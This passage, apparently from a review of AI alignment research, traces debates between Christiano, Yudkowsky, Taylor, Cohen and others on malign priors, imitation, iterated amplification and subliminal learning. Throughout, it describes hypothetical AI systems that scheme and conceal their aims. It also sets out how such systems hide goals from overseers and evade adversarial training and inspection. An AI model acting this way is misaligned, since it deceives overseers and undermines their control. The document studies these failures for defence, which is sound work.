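Christiano described the agents as giving up some of their weight to gain influence. The disguised program can do this and still outweigh the honest one. Suppose it starts with a 20-bit advantage and then errs as badly as the strategic model did over the city's data centre. Once the true answer arrives, its advantage falls by about 9 bits. After two such errors, it would still have about four times the honest program's weight.

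One possible fix is to let the predictor account for its own situation, so that honest programs also benefit from the anthropic update. But the agents could then guess the record in advance and run many predictors that see the same record followed by a message the agents chose. A predictor that estimates its most likely location would conclude that it is one of theirs. If the predictor can recognize simulations, the agents could use real planets as "zoos" and have nanobots there influence what the person in the room writes.

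The predictor could instead give more weight to places with more influence over the universe, since a natural Earth matters more than one planet in a zoo. Someone would have to specify in advance which parts of the universe matter, and the agents could exploit any mistake. *Some problems with making induction benign* is pessimistic about getting this right.

A penalty on slow programs looks more promising, because simulating a universe takes a very long time. But a short, fast program might use abstract reasoning, rather than simulation, to predict what aliens would do. A commenter asked how such a program could work out which message to send without simulating the aliens who choose it. This is a good question, because a program that can predict the aliens' wishes only vaguely can't do much to serve them.

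The same issue affects neural networks. A large enough convolutional network could in principle run the Game of Life, because it applies the same parameters at many positions. Christiano pointed out that networks that never reuse parameters are probably safe, because training would have to set separate parameters for every step of the simulation. Today's language models reuse parameters, but they perform a fixed number of steps for each word, far too few to simulate the evolution of a civilization. If they contain an agent, training probably produced it more directly.

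### Whether the agents are worth their length

Cohen and Hutter accept that Christiano's hypothesis is coherent but deny that a predictor would give it much weight. They compare two explanations of the person's recorded answers. The first is that the record is a sample from the important and exploitable systems in the universe. The second is that intelligent beings chose to broadcast a sample from those systems. The second explanation contains everything in the first and adds the beings, so the first should be shorter, and it includes nobody who plans to deceive the users. Cohen and Hutter add that the beings would have to not mind the resources the scheme used or never learning whether it worked. They also argue that if the second explanation were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives too.

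They also reject Christiano's opening point about the camera. The agents have to pick out the same camera as the honest program, so neither avoids the complexity of specifying its location.

Christiano's answer to the first objection was that a program that samples directly from the important systems has to define the universal prior. He thought that definition would take far more bits than describing a simple world whose inhabitants work it out for themselves. Cohen replied in 2021 that the inhabitants face the same overhead, and that worlds that give rise to simple computations should be at least as common as worlds that give rise to life.

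The two also disagreed about whether the agents could influence the output. Cohen considered a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. The agents have no evidence inside their simulated world about which it does, so they face 3⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities. Guessing correctly would take about 127 bits, far more than the 20 or 30 that Christiano allowed for the whole arrangement. Christiano replied that very few output rules happen to record what one particular camera sees, either. He argued that agents who deliberately build beacons for many possible rules should match far more of them than people who built a camera without thinking about output rules.

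Cohen's 127 bits therefore can't settle the dispute, because the honest program's output rule also adds to its length. The answer depends on the difference in length between the two kinds of program, and nobody has written either one. Cohen and Hutter do show that Christiano's conclusion requires not only that the agents be clever, but also that specifying the shortlist through them take fewer bits than writing it down.

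### Whether an ideal reasoner would need such help

Taylor asked in February 2017 why a good reasoner would rely on an agent with other aims. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, she imagines an AI that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens may design a rocket that works but also carries robots that serve them.

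Taylor's toy model represents a rocket design as a string of bits. A hash function scrambles each design into a fixed-length code, and the rocket works only if that code begins with 100 zeros. The design's first bit determines whether it is treacherous. The aliens know working designs of both kinds, but the AI knows none. It would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to find one by trial and error, but it can check a design with a single calculation. The AI cares more about getting a working rocket than avoiding treachery, so it accepts the treacherous design the aliens offer.

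Taylor found this odd because the AI is running the simulation, so an ideal reasoner should be able to learn whatever the aliens know and choose the safe design itself. She thought the problem might remain if simulating agents with other values were the most efficient way to discover certain facts and the AI couldn't extract those facts directly. Logical inductors, which estimate the probability of mathematical claims by combining the bets of many simple traders, have a version of this problem, because some traders bet correctly on a claim before the combined estimate becomes accurate.

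A commenter suspected that extracting all the hidden knowledge would conflict with running efficiently. Taylor's follow-up, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, considers the case where efficiency matters and argues that such agents would probably have defences against daemons. A commenter there doubted that a well-built mind develops sophisticated daemons, since the human visual system doesn't seem to attempt a takeover. These arguments offer only limited reassurance about imitators, because training doesn't have to produce an ideal or maximally efficient reasoner.

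### Christiano and MIRI on "messy" AI

Taylor also tried to explain why Christiano and MIRI, by which she meant mainly Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, favoured such different research although they agreed about much of the danger. Both sides thought that a search for capable minds would tend to find ones with values unlike ours, and that advanced agents would by default gather resources and deceive their operators. They disagreed about what to do with "messy" AI, which developers find by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments to a network's parameters) or by brute-force search. Christiano wanted to align it, while MIRI wanted to replace it with designs based on clear principles, or at least to restrict messy components severely.

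MIRI thought researchers should understand intelligence well enough to write down an idealized version of it. For board games, the minimax algorithm is such a version. It chooses the move with the best result against the opponent's best replies, and anyone who understands it can explain why a program that uses it makes a particular move. Nobody can explain a messy system's choices this way, so MIRI found it strange to assume that such a system would be aligned.

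Taylor illustrated the danger with a search for a short program that turns a large amount of internet data into a policy that performs well on many tasks. One such program simulates random physical worlds, each containing an input-output terminal, one after another until something uses the terminal. It then passes the data in and takes the policy out. Whoever used the terminal probably belongs to a civilization with values of its own. Taylor put the chance that this yields an unaligned policy at more than one in a billion, which corresponds to only about 30 bits.

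According to Taylor, Christiano mostly shared this concern and supported theoretical research on it, though not quite the research MIRI had planned. But he expected the details of good reasoning to be as messy as biology, and thought learning was the best way to acquire them. He also thought safety researchers, as a small part of the field, were unlikely to invent better methods than everyone else. He wanted a general recipe for turning whatever methods worked into aligned systems that were nearly as capable. If no recipe existed for some method, clearly showing why might persuade developers to treat it with care.

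Soares hoped instead that a project with better principles or better coordination could gain a large lead. He doubted that systems like Christiano's would help much, because they might need to be good at predicting people doing work as hard as research. Taylor remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's plan, but noted that finding one good system may be far easier than finding a way to align all the bad ones.

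Dai was more pessimistic than either side. In a comment on Taylor's account, he wrote that alignment with complex human values was unlikely to come "for free". An aligned system would be more complex than one with a simple goal, so it would take more time and money to design, maintain and secure. For example, a human controller at the core of an AI would be harder to protect than a simple instruction to make paperclips. Each new version would also risk losing the alignment. Dai didn't expect a neat proof that efficient aligned systems were impossible, because he thought they almost certainly existed among all possible designs. He expected many untidy difficulties to make them slower and more expensive to build.

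Christiano accepted that alignment could require extra work, but he hoped this work would grow more slowly than the project itself. He saw no obvious reason to expect an overhead of 1,000 percent instead of 0.1 percent. He also named a case that might defeat his most ambitious goal. A translation system could learn a model of how people judge translations, then search for the translation that the model rates highest. He didn't yet know how to build an aligned system that could match it.

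Another commenter asked whether anyone could trust a powerful system without a mathematical theory of why it was safe. Christiano gave an imitator as an example of one that people might trust. He argued that if we expect a system to behave intelligently only because it copies an intelligent person, it might be unproblematic even without new theory, depending on the person. He added that nobody yet knew how to build an imitator, let alone one that could compete with the best systems trained by reward. The commenter replied that such a system would be merely human, and that the more its builders relied on heuristic learning instead of emulating a brain, the more likely a subtle error was to distort the person's values.

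## How much safety survives an imperfect copy, 2018

Yudkowsky also worried that small errors in a learned copy could distort a person's values. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), his critique of iterated amplification, he accepted that an exact copy of a good person would be as safe as that person, but asked how quickly that safety disappears as the copy becomes less exact.

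### What an exact copy would guarantee

Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano and Carl Shulman, another researcher on the risks of advanced AI, reasonably aligned. He would have been more or less content to give either of them control of the universe, because he expected they would later give it back. An exact copy of either man would deserve the same trust, because it would have the same alignment properties.

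Yudkowsky was most interested in exact copying's ability to avoid a problem he called X-and-only-X. In his example, developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each candidate on thousands of scrambled cubes, count its moves and turn the results into a training score. This score measures X, the ability to solve cubes. But the program also does Y, which is to switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. It could solve every test cube in very few moves while sending these signals.

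Developers who suspected a radio signal could look for it with an antenna. But they want a program that nobody and nothing has optimized for any hidden purpose, and no list of tests covers every purpose. They can run the program to see whether it achieves X, but its behaviour on test cubes may not reveal whether it was built only for X, because that depends on how it came about.

Yudkowsky thought this would put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they would first have to solve a new research problem, while a careless team could plug in the score for X and start training. He thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a project.

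An exact copy avoids the problem because the guarantee comes from the person, not from inspection. If she would write a cube solver without a hidden transmitter, so would her copy, and nobody has to think of checking for radio signals in advance. The same goes for every other Y that she wouldn't slip in. If she had a hidden purpose, the copy would have it too.

Christiano described the problem a little differently. Reinforcement learning optimizes an agent only for X, he said, but can produce an agent that itself optimizes for Y, so the agent's actions end up serving both. He agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but he didn't think it was plausible, and he planned to rely on other safeguards, mainly a smarter overseer and checks for worst-case behaviour.

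### What "close" means

A copy can be close to the original in several ways, and Yudkowsky thought that how much safety remains depends on which one applies.

An imperfect copy's outputs might differ only slightly from the person's. Suppose the person's cube solver is a file of a million bits, and the copy's version differs in 400 of them. Treated as lists of zeros and ones, the files are separated by a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) of 20, out of a possible 1,000. Yet 400 bits can hold about a dozen machine instructions, enough to fetch a larger hostile program from somewhere else. Random changes of this size would rarely do anything like that. But there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which 400 bits to change, and an optimizer with its own aim could search for a useful one. Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear "pretty damn fast" against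 clever changes of this kind.

He was much happier with a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano except that it is 5 IQ points less intelligent. Such a copy would not want to hide a transmitter and would be slightly less able to, so its programs would probably just be a bit worse. He called this a pretty good guarantee, provided the developers know for certain that the lost intelligence is the only difference.

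That condition is very hard to meet, because training offers no way to adjust intelligence alone. Christiano's block-stacking robot differed from its teacher only in speed, but with the wrong score, that difference was enough to make it always fail. A network that can't quite match a person may lose some abilities and keep others, and it may fill the gaps with behaviour the person would never choose. Christiano nevertheless aimed for something like the less intelligent copy. He expected his imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place", but wanted to arrange training so that being a lot dumber wouldn't make them unaligned.

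Yudkowsky's other case is a copy that passes the Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it apart from a human. He thought this copy would lose all protection against X-and-only-X. Passing the test rules out only the differences that a judge would notice, and the hidden transmitter isn't one of them. For the same reason, he thought that people couldn't make an untrusted superintelligence safe by checking its outputs for obviously bad consequences. Taylor's pictures with encrypted messages are another example of a difference that a judge would miss, even a judge much better than a human.

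Imitation training doesn't directly measure any of these kinds of closeness, but the imitation loss limits how often the copy gives answers that the person would never give. If the copy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by e bits per answer, the total probability of such answers is at most 1 − 2^(−e). An excess of 0.001 bits limits them to about 0.07 percent. Unlike the Turing test, this limit covers hidden transmitters too, because it doesn't require anyone to recognize one.

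But the guarantee is weak in practice. An excess of a tenth of a bit per word adds up to 100 bits over a 1,000-word answer, which puts the limit so close to 100 percent that it rules out almost nothing. The developers usually can't measure the excess. The limit is also only an average, so it wouldn't have stopped the strategic transit model.

### Copies of copies

Iterated amplification makes copies of systems that already contain copies. Yudkowsky used D for the degree of imperfection that a particular version of the scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much imperfection. A DD-imitation is an imperfect copy of an amplified system made of D-imitations, such as a model that learns from H working with copies of an earlier model. He said he would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed all of the following:

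- Before unaligned AI systems end the world, developers can build systems powerful enough to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations.
- Both kinds robustly preserve the goodness of the people they copy, despite the imperfections.
- Many D-imitations together can carry out a pivotal act, an action big enough to remove the danger from other AI projects, and the alignment of the parts really does align the whole. DD-imitations preserve this property.
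- Developers can either trust one very powerful AI to imitate faithfully or find an affordable way to get faithful imitations from many AIs that they don't trust.

On the last condition, he asked why developers who could trust such an AI to imitate people wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. If they had to combine untrusted AIs instead, he wanted the method to slow the project down by a factor of about 20, not a million, and to need only about 100 trustworthy people, which already seemed to him a huge demand. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless, but he didn't consider a need for a million people fatal.

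A calculation shows why DD-imitations need their own condition. Suppose, as before, that H always consults two copies, and that each round of distillation adds an error to one answer in a million. Suppose also that H never catches a bad reply, and that one bad reply ruins the final answer. After twenty rounds, the model stands in for about a million people, and there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them has made an error.

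If H lets through only one in four bad replies, the error rate settles at about two in a million, however many rounds there are. As long as fewer than half get through, H's checks remove errors faster than the growing tree adds them. But this assumes that errors are accidents. A copy with its own aim would prefer errors that H can't catch, so nearly all of its bad replies could get through even if H is careful.

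Yudkowsky also argued that a system made entirely of perfect, well-meaning copies might not be well-meaning itself. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules well enough to answer questions in Chinese. Christiano had once described amplification to him as people who each live for a single day and pass messages along, with nobody seeing the whole picture, and Yudkowsky called this a Chinese Room Bureaucracy. He asked how people who can barely learn algebra in a day could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus, without running a program they don't understand. In that case they couldn't tell whether the program was being used for good or evil, so their good intentions would have no effect on it. Christiano replied that he had never claimed that aligned parts make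 an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, but thought the disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into pieces, which experiments on simple tasks might settle. This is a fair answer to the Chinese room, but he still needs a way to recognize harmful optimization at every step, including in the distilled copies.

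### "Weird squiggles"

In July 2018, Alex Zhu published an FAQ on Christiano's research agenda, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Yudkowsky replied with a long comment describing in more detail the errors he expected. He guessed that Christiano thought enough computing power could turn a system that mostly does what people want into a very exact reproduction of what they want. Yudkowsky thought gradient descent would instead leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned.

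A squiggle is a place where the function departs from the intended behaviour on an input that looks ordinary. His evidence was adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, altered slightly so that a network mislabels them even though they look normal to people. He didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. Some might become daemons, and others might just make the system fail when something searched hard for unusual inputs.

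Ordinary tests can easily miss a squiggle. Suppose one affects a single input in a billion. A test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. But a planner that compares a trillion inputs will come across about a thousand affected ones, and if the squiggle makes these look unusually good, the planner will choose one.

Yudkowsky thought squiggles would also spoil the later rounds of amplification. People can treat gradient descent as neutral, in that it has no goals of its own, but he thought this stops being true of an optimizer powerful enough to reproduce human thought from examples. If gradient descent produces a first AI full of squiggles, and that AI helps train the next one, the second round doesn't have a neutral optimizer.

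Christiano said he didn't really know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. He argued that if a model performs badly on unusual inputs, developers can collect the ones it meets, train on those, and repeat until errors become rare. This fails only if a single error is enough to cause a disaster, such as the model dismantling the mechanism that would have corrected it. Christiano thought that avoiding such errors didn't require exactly matching a complicated pattern of human behaviour. A model could stay very far from anything catastrophic, and developers could train it specifically to do so. On adversarial examples, he guessed that getting every altered image right takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right, and that with enough of both, training on altered images would work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

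Another commenter doubted that avoiding catastrophe could be a separate, easier task. If an AI helps with something as large as preventing nuclear war, many small decisions that are wrong in the same way can add up to a catastrophe, even if none looks catastrophic alone. This objection also applies to imitators, because all copies of a model share its quirks and will tend to make the same mistakes.

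Yudkowsky expected corrigibility to be especially hard to copy. He thought it probably had a simpler core than human values as a whole, but that deferring to someone else is an unnatural way for a mind to work. He compared it to a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17) and never lets its other reasoning correct the mistake. Such a mind might be possible, but people would be very unlikely to get one by training on examples of how they think it would behave. A model might likewise learn to defer at a human level of intelligence and stop when it became smarter. Christiano replied that he wasn't counting on deference carrying over to new situations. He wanted to know how much larger a model has to be if it must behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. He put the chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI systems grew at more than one in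 three, and took Yudkowsky to be over 90 percent sure that they wouldn't.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2018, neither man could point to an experiment on what else a language model learns when it learns to imitate another model's outputs. Cloud and colleagues published one in 2025, reporting an effect they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, a teacher model had some trait, and a student model learned to imitate the teacher on a task unrelated to that trait.

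Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They gave the teacher a standing instruction to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies made up entirely of numbers and separators, and trained the student on 10,000 of them without showing it the teacher's instruction. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. When the animal was a wolf and the model was a version of Qwen, "wolf" appeared in 8.9 percent of answers before training and in up to 50.4 percent afterwards. When they trained and questioned the student under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9 percent.

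Other data besides number lists can carry such traits. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, got similar results with computer code and paraphrased text, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in seven new tasks. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. So a person who reads all the training data and removes every trace of a trait can't be sure the student won't learn it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out the same limit. This supports Yudkowsky's view that passing a human judge's inspection guarantees very little.

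Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that both models start from the same parameters. The idea fits in a few lines if squared error stands in for the imitation loss. Let Δ be the small change to the shared parameters that gives the teacher its trait. For some input, let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, and one step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by

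s = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · s = η · |JΔ|²

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or sideways, but never away from them. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, the theory assumes a single step from the shared starting point, whereas real training takes many. It also doesn't promise that the trait will become visible. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins, for example.

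Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction acts mostly like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its number lists, students picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing the change along the student's own vector after training removed more than half of the new behaviour. In these cases, copying the teacher's outputs also copied part of the internal state behind them.

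### Whether the models must share a base

In the original experiments, the trait didn't pass between models with different starting points. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still gives this as the rule, while *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says only that the effect is most consistent when both models share a starting point. The second, more cautious wording is now better. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small language models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, their size or their design. For every student that learned from a biased teacher, they also trained control students on numbers from an unbiased one. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control.

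| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless noted) | Students above every control | Median rise among those students | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
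| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but it is usually far weaker. The medians overstate the typical effect between different models because they leave out the students that didn't beat every control. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students had also become worse at ordinary language.

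Transfer between models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The student writes ordinary text, and the teacher gives a probability for each possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the teacher gives a probability for "bear" even where the word doesn't appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation for one pair of different-sized models, almost none of the effect remained.

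Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a training method that freezes a model and learns a small correction to it. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized corrections and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with small corrections, and only with optimizers that adapt the step size for each parameter. But Tang and colleagues found it in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters without a small correction or an adaptive optimizer, so neither is always necessary. Their result doesn't show that the effect would survive full training in the larger models that the other two groups used.

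The effect also depends heavily on context. The Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers under the standing instruction it had seen in training, but in 12.9 percent without any standing instruction, so a test in the second setting would have shown little wrong. Testing it on more number lists wouldn't have shown the developers what it says about animals. This resembles the squiggles that Yudkowsky predicted, because ordinary training data changed the model's behaviour in an area that the obvious tests don't cover. But the student became more like its teacher, whereas a squiggle is a failure to match the demonstrator.

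### From model teachers to human ones

These results don't support the hope that a model that imitates a decent person also absorbs that person's decency. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of this kind have used teachers that favour something, so they don't show whether the student gains the preference or only has the favoured thing more in mind. A student that keeps mentioning owls after training on lists of numbers from an owl-loving teacher may not value owls in any way that would guide its plans.

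The person in iterated amplification also isn't a neural network with the same parameters as the model, so the argument from shared parameters doesn't apply. None of these experiments used a human teacher. Transfer through number lists was mostly weak even between language models with different starting points, although such models have similar designs and are trained on human text. So there is little reason to expect a person's unstated motives, good or bad, to reach a model through this channel. The model can still infer motives from what the person says.

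The results matter more for later rounds of amplification, when copies of the previous model do much of the demonstrator's work. It would be natural for developers to start each new model from the previous one or from the same base, and subliminal learning is strongest under those conditions. A trait that the first model picked up by accident could then pass to the second through answers in which H sees nothing wrong. A DD-imitation could therefore be worse than the human-checked answers it learned from. H's own contribution might dilute the signal, and the size of the effect is unknown because nobody has tested it in an amplification experiment. Starting each round from an unrelated base should weaken the effect, though the results of Tang and colleagues suggest that it might not eliminate it.

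## Safeguards that do not need an exact copy, 2018

Christiano didn't expect anyone to build an exact copy of a person, so his plan couldn't depend on one. In his replies to Yudkowsky in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he accepted that the imitations would often be wrong, as long as they did no harmful optimization. To ensure this, he wanted an overseer who could see why a model chose an action, and training methods that prevented disasters on inputs nobody had tried.

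Christiano distinguished benign from malign failures. In a benign failure, the model performs badly in a situation it can't handle, as when a transit planner misreads an unusual map and puts a station in a lake. In a malign failure, the model remains competent but works towards a goal nobody intended, as the strategic transit model did when it recommended handing over the data centre. Benign failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they don't systematically favour one outcome over human interests. Christiano thought that eliminating them in every situation was neither necessary nor possible. He considered malign failures less likely, and possibly avoidable even in the worst case.

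The line between the two kinds of failure isn't always clear. Suppose a system guesses a person's preferences and then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies the guess. A small error in the guess is an innocent mistake, but the search can turn it into a plan the person would hate. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible models would keep the two kinds separate, but he called this hope highly speculative.

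One commenter accused Christiano of self-delusion for claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, when even human employees have aims that differ from their employers'. Christiano replied that removing the pressure was his goal, and that he hadn't claimed to have reached it. He added that human employees bring along everything evolution gave them. He also listed ways harmful optimization could still get into an amplified system. The people in it might optimize deliberately to compete, and ideas that spread well might take over among the copies. The imitated person might also sometimes scheme. He said he was struggling with these problems but saw plausible approaches.

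### Informed oversight

Informed oversight means that the overseer can find out everything the model knows about how good its proposed action is. An early example was an AI that makes art for an overseer who wants original work. The AI may know that it has copied an obscure painting when the overseer doesn't.

Suppose the strategic transit model recommends a contract for ticket machines because one clause gives the planning system control of extra computers. H might read the contract and find the clause unremarkable. An informed overseer would see that the clause weighed heavily in the model's choice, and could ask why it should matter for planning transit. Christiano hoped to deal with X-and-only-X this way, since the overseer wouldn't have to guess the hidden purpose in advance.

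The overseer has to be smarter than the model and have some access to its thinking. Christiano suggested that the model share parameters with a second model that generates explanations. The explaining model could then draw on the same internal representations that produced the action.

An imitator may still need informed oversight, even though its training target is H's answer. In a later discussion, someone asked whether the problem disappears if the model learns from examples instead of rewards. The reply was that the training target is then fine without informed oversight, but the trained model might still have an aim of its own, which only an informed overseer could detect.

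Getting honest explanations is difficult. Christiano had considered rewarding a model with the overseer's rating of its action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the rating and the bonus can conflict. Suppose the overseer would give the ticket-machine contract 8 points if it looked sound but only 3 after understanding the clause, and an honest explanation earns 4 points. The model then gets 7 points if it explains the clause and 8 if it doesn't. A bonus of more than 5 points would fix this case, but nobody knows in advance how much a model could gain by hiding something.

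The overseer could instead look directly at the computation behind the action. *Informed oversight*, a wiki page on the problem, notes that this only helps an overseer who already understands something about how the model's mind is built. Another proposal was to reject every action that the overseer doesn't understand. But almost every action has many consequences that people don't understand, so this rule would either reject nearly everything or need a way to tell which consequences matter. One commenter suggested that the overseer might only need to establish that the model isn't doing anything malign, which could be much easier than understanding it fully.

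Christiano made a similar argument about daemons. A daemon has to think about how to subvert the system, and those thoughts are part of its computation. If H and many copies can break the computation into pieces small enough to understand, they can find the daemon even if they couldn't have invented it. This wouldn't work if the daemon's reasoning made sense only as a whole.

### Preventing failures on untried inputs

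Informed oversight can reveal a bad action only if someone examines it. The strategic transit model might behave perfectly until it receives question 10,001, so Christiano also wanted some assurance about inputs that nobody had examined. In February 2018, he set the goal of a model that never gives an output the overseer would recognize as catastrophic. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was among the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning might prove impossible. By then he had given up on comparing the predictions of a large ensemble of models, which left adversarial training, verification and transparency.

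In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, and developers train the model on whatever it finds. For the transit model, the adversary would generate thousands of unusual requests until one of them produced the handover. But later failures may be far harder to find than earlier ones. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The adversary would then find the first 24 in a little over a year, and a search a thousand times as long would find only about ten more. The world is much more complex than any training procedure, so the model would eventually fail in ways the adversary had missed.

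Christiano therefore looked for ways to make the adversary's job easier. For example, the strategic model might recommend the handover only after receiving a document with the city's cryptographic signature, which an adversary without the key couldn't forge. But if the developers let the adversary set some of the model's internal activity directly, it could make the model behave as though it had verified the signature, and then check what the model recommended. The developers would have to restrict this power, because an adversary that can change anything inside a model can make even a safe model fail.

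The developers could also count dangerous thinking as a failure, even when it didn't lead to a dangerous output. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by a researcher Christiano mentored at OpenAI, builds a research agenda on this approach to address models that perform well throughout training but behave unacceptably on some later input.

Verification aims for a mathematical proof that no input leads to bad behaviour. It would rule out the handover without anyone finding question 10,001. But proving anything about a large network is extremely hard, and nobody can write "never undermine the city's control" as a formula. Christiano suggested using a learned model of the overseer as the specification. This model could be very slow, because developers would need it only while checking the fast system. If they had a trustworthy model of H, they could combine copies of it into a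 trustworthy model of the amplified overseer and use that to check the next system.

A commenter objected that verification methods usually assume unlimited fast access to the specification, and that they might need vastly more queries than training does. Christiano answered that this depends on how hard the property is. If nearly every network is close to one with the property, and the task uses almost all of the network's capacity, the proof might add little work. The commenter agreed that the objection wasn't a clear obstacle.

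Transparency means examining the model's internal reasoning. Christiano illustrated it with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens remove everyone who refuses, and after a few generations the remaining humans always solve the problems, so the aliens might conclude that the humans are reliable. If the aliens could see inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only to avoid death and would stop at the first chance of escape.

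Christiano was optimistic because a malign failure requires intelligence, and gradient descent can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. A model that competently betrays its users must therefore use parts that also run on ordinary training examples, though under different conditions. The strategic transit model, for example, doesn't recommend the handover during training, but on every one of the 10,000 questions it works out what H would say and why saying it serves its own aim. An overseer with good enough tools could detect this reasoning while the model answers a routine question about bus fares. Christiano warned that the argument was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

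If developers keep training the model until the tools find nothing wrong, they may remove only the failures they can understand. Christiano advised treating a serious failure found with the tools as a near miss and rethinking the whole project.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the first of the three techniques on a filter meant to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The researchers built a tool to help people find injuries that the filter missed, then trained the filter on them. This roughly doubled the time people needed to find another failure. One commenter had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) still described all contemporary machine-learning systems as vulnerable to adversarial attack.

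These results count against the hope that searching will find every bad input. But a filter that misses an oddly worded injury makes a benign error, and Christiano never expected to eliminate benign errors. The experiment also lacked an overseer much smarter than the model, and he thought having one would make the techniques far more likely to work.

### Why each round depends on the last

Both safeguards need an overseer that is smarter than the model, and amplification was meant to supply one. When developers train A[n+1], the overseer is H helped by many copies of A[n]. If A[n] is safe, this group can inspect A[n+1]. If A[n+1] passes, its copies can help H inspect A[n+2], and so on. The first overseer is H with almost no help, so the first model must be simple enough for a person to check.

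If a model with a hidden aim passes inspection once, its copies become H's assistants in the next round. They could then explain away suspicious activity in the new model, and H would have no better assistants to ask. A failure of either safeguard could therefore spoil every later round.

Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either informed oversight or worst-case reliability was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He considered both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be extremely pessimistic. He also thought that MIRI's more theoretical research would run into the same problems unless it gave up large-scale machine learning, and giving that up seemed to him a very serious handicap.

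Rohin Shah summarized the exchange that year in his *Alignment Newsletter*, and a commenter quoted his summary under *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He was most worried that the copies would be imperfect and that people might not be able to break down every important task. He was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight, provided that tools for interpreting networks became strong. He was much less optimistic if the plan also had to rely on methods like verification, which he doubted would work for very large systems. Shah's view fits the argument better than a general verdict for or against Christiano would, because the other methods depend heavily on seeing inside the model. Without tools for that, the adversary has to guess at inputs and the overseer has to trust explanations.

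### A target with room for error

Christiano had another reason to accept imperfect copies. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that a corrigible AI tolerates errors in its values, because it helps its operators find and correct them.

Most agents would want any successor they build to share their goals, so a slight error in those goals persists or grows from one generation to the next. A corrigible agent instead wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows the overseer would want that knowledge to improve. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, rather than balancing on a beam.

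If each round of training adds one unit of error and nothing corrects it, the total after twenty rounds is 20 units. If the overseer and a cooperative model halve the existing error before each new unit is added, the total never exceeds 2. But this requires the model to keep cooperating, so the argument fails if the error ever becomes large enough to stop the model from cooperating.

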